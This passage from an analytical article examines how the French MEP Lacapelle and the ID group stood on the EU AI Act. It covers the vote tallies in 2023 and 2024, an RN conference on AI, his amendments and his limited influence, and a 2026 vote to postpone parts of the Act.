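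The Parliament approved its position the next day by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Talks with national governments began that month and ended in a deal in December. The final vote on 13 March 2024 was 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024).

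These totals are weak evidence of how Lacapelle or his group voted. ID had about 60 members, so in June 2023 they could all have abstained or all have voted in favour. In March 2024 there were too few votes against, and too few abstentions, for the whole group to have done either, unless many members were absent. The speeches in the 2023 debate suggest that at least some of ID leaned towards support, but speeches are weaker evidence than votes.

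### AI as a question of power

Five days after the June vote, ID's foundation held a conference on AI in Paris. Mathilde Androuët, another RN MEP, opened it and Bardella closed it. The programme, which appears in the Patriots for Europe Foundation's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025), also lists Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, an RN deputy who led a study group on digital sovereignty in the National Assembly. It does not list Lacapelle, the party's shadow rapporteur. He may have been busy or uninterested, but the party evidently did not need him to present its ideas on AI.

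Androuët described AI as a source of national and European power and worried that Europe was becoming a spectator to competition between the United States and China. She also feared that regulation could harm individual freedom. Lacapelle came closer to her thinking in his later interview with Dobrijević, when he counted AI among the projects that European countries should share. Such a project would need shared funding and joint decisions, and he did not explain how these would fit with his wish to put national law first.

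He seems to have taken no position on the most severe risks, such as advanced AI escaping human control or causing mass deaths. Amendment 642 comes closest because it would have kept people in charge of decisions, but it applied to ordinary high-risk systems like hiring tools. Other MEPs raised the subject in June 2023. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, cited a survey in which half of AI researchers saw a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction. Olivier predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence in 2029, but the danger he saw was that Europe would fall further behind.

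### How much he obtained

The other groups did not need ID's votes, so they had little reason to make concessions to Lacapelle. Even if all of ID's roughly 60 members had been among the 499 who voted for the text in June 2023 and had voted against it instead, it would still have passed by about 440 votes to 90. Facial recognition offered his group its best chance of influence, because the EPP had broken with the committees' text and needed allies. However, his ten-year threshold was far from what the EPP wanted.

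The final Act is close to amendment 426. It bans manipulation that seriously distorts behaviour and harms people, even if nobody intended the harm. Lacapelle may have argued for this in the negotiations, but so may many others, and his group was one of the smaller ones involved. His proposals on national powers, data and human approval were more distinctive, but on those subjects the Act took a different approach or adopted something much milder.

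On 16 June 2026, nearly two years after Lacapelle left the European Parliament, it approved a revision that postpones parts of the Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). In its earlier negotiating position, the Parliament had supported postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products under EU safety law to 2 August 2028, according to *European Parliament adopts its position on AI Omnibus*, a summary by the trade body European Outdoor Group.
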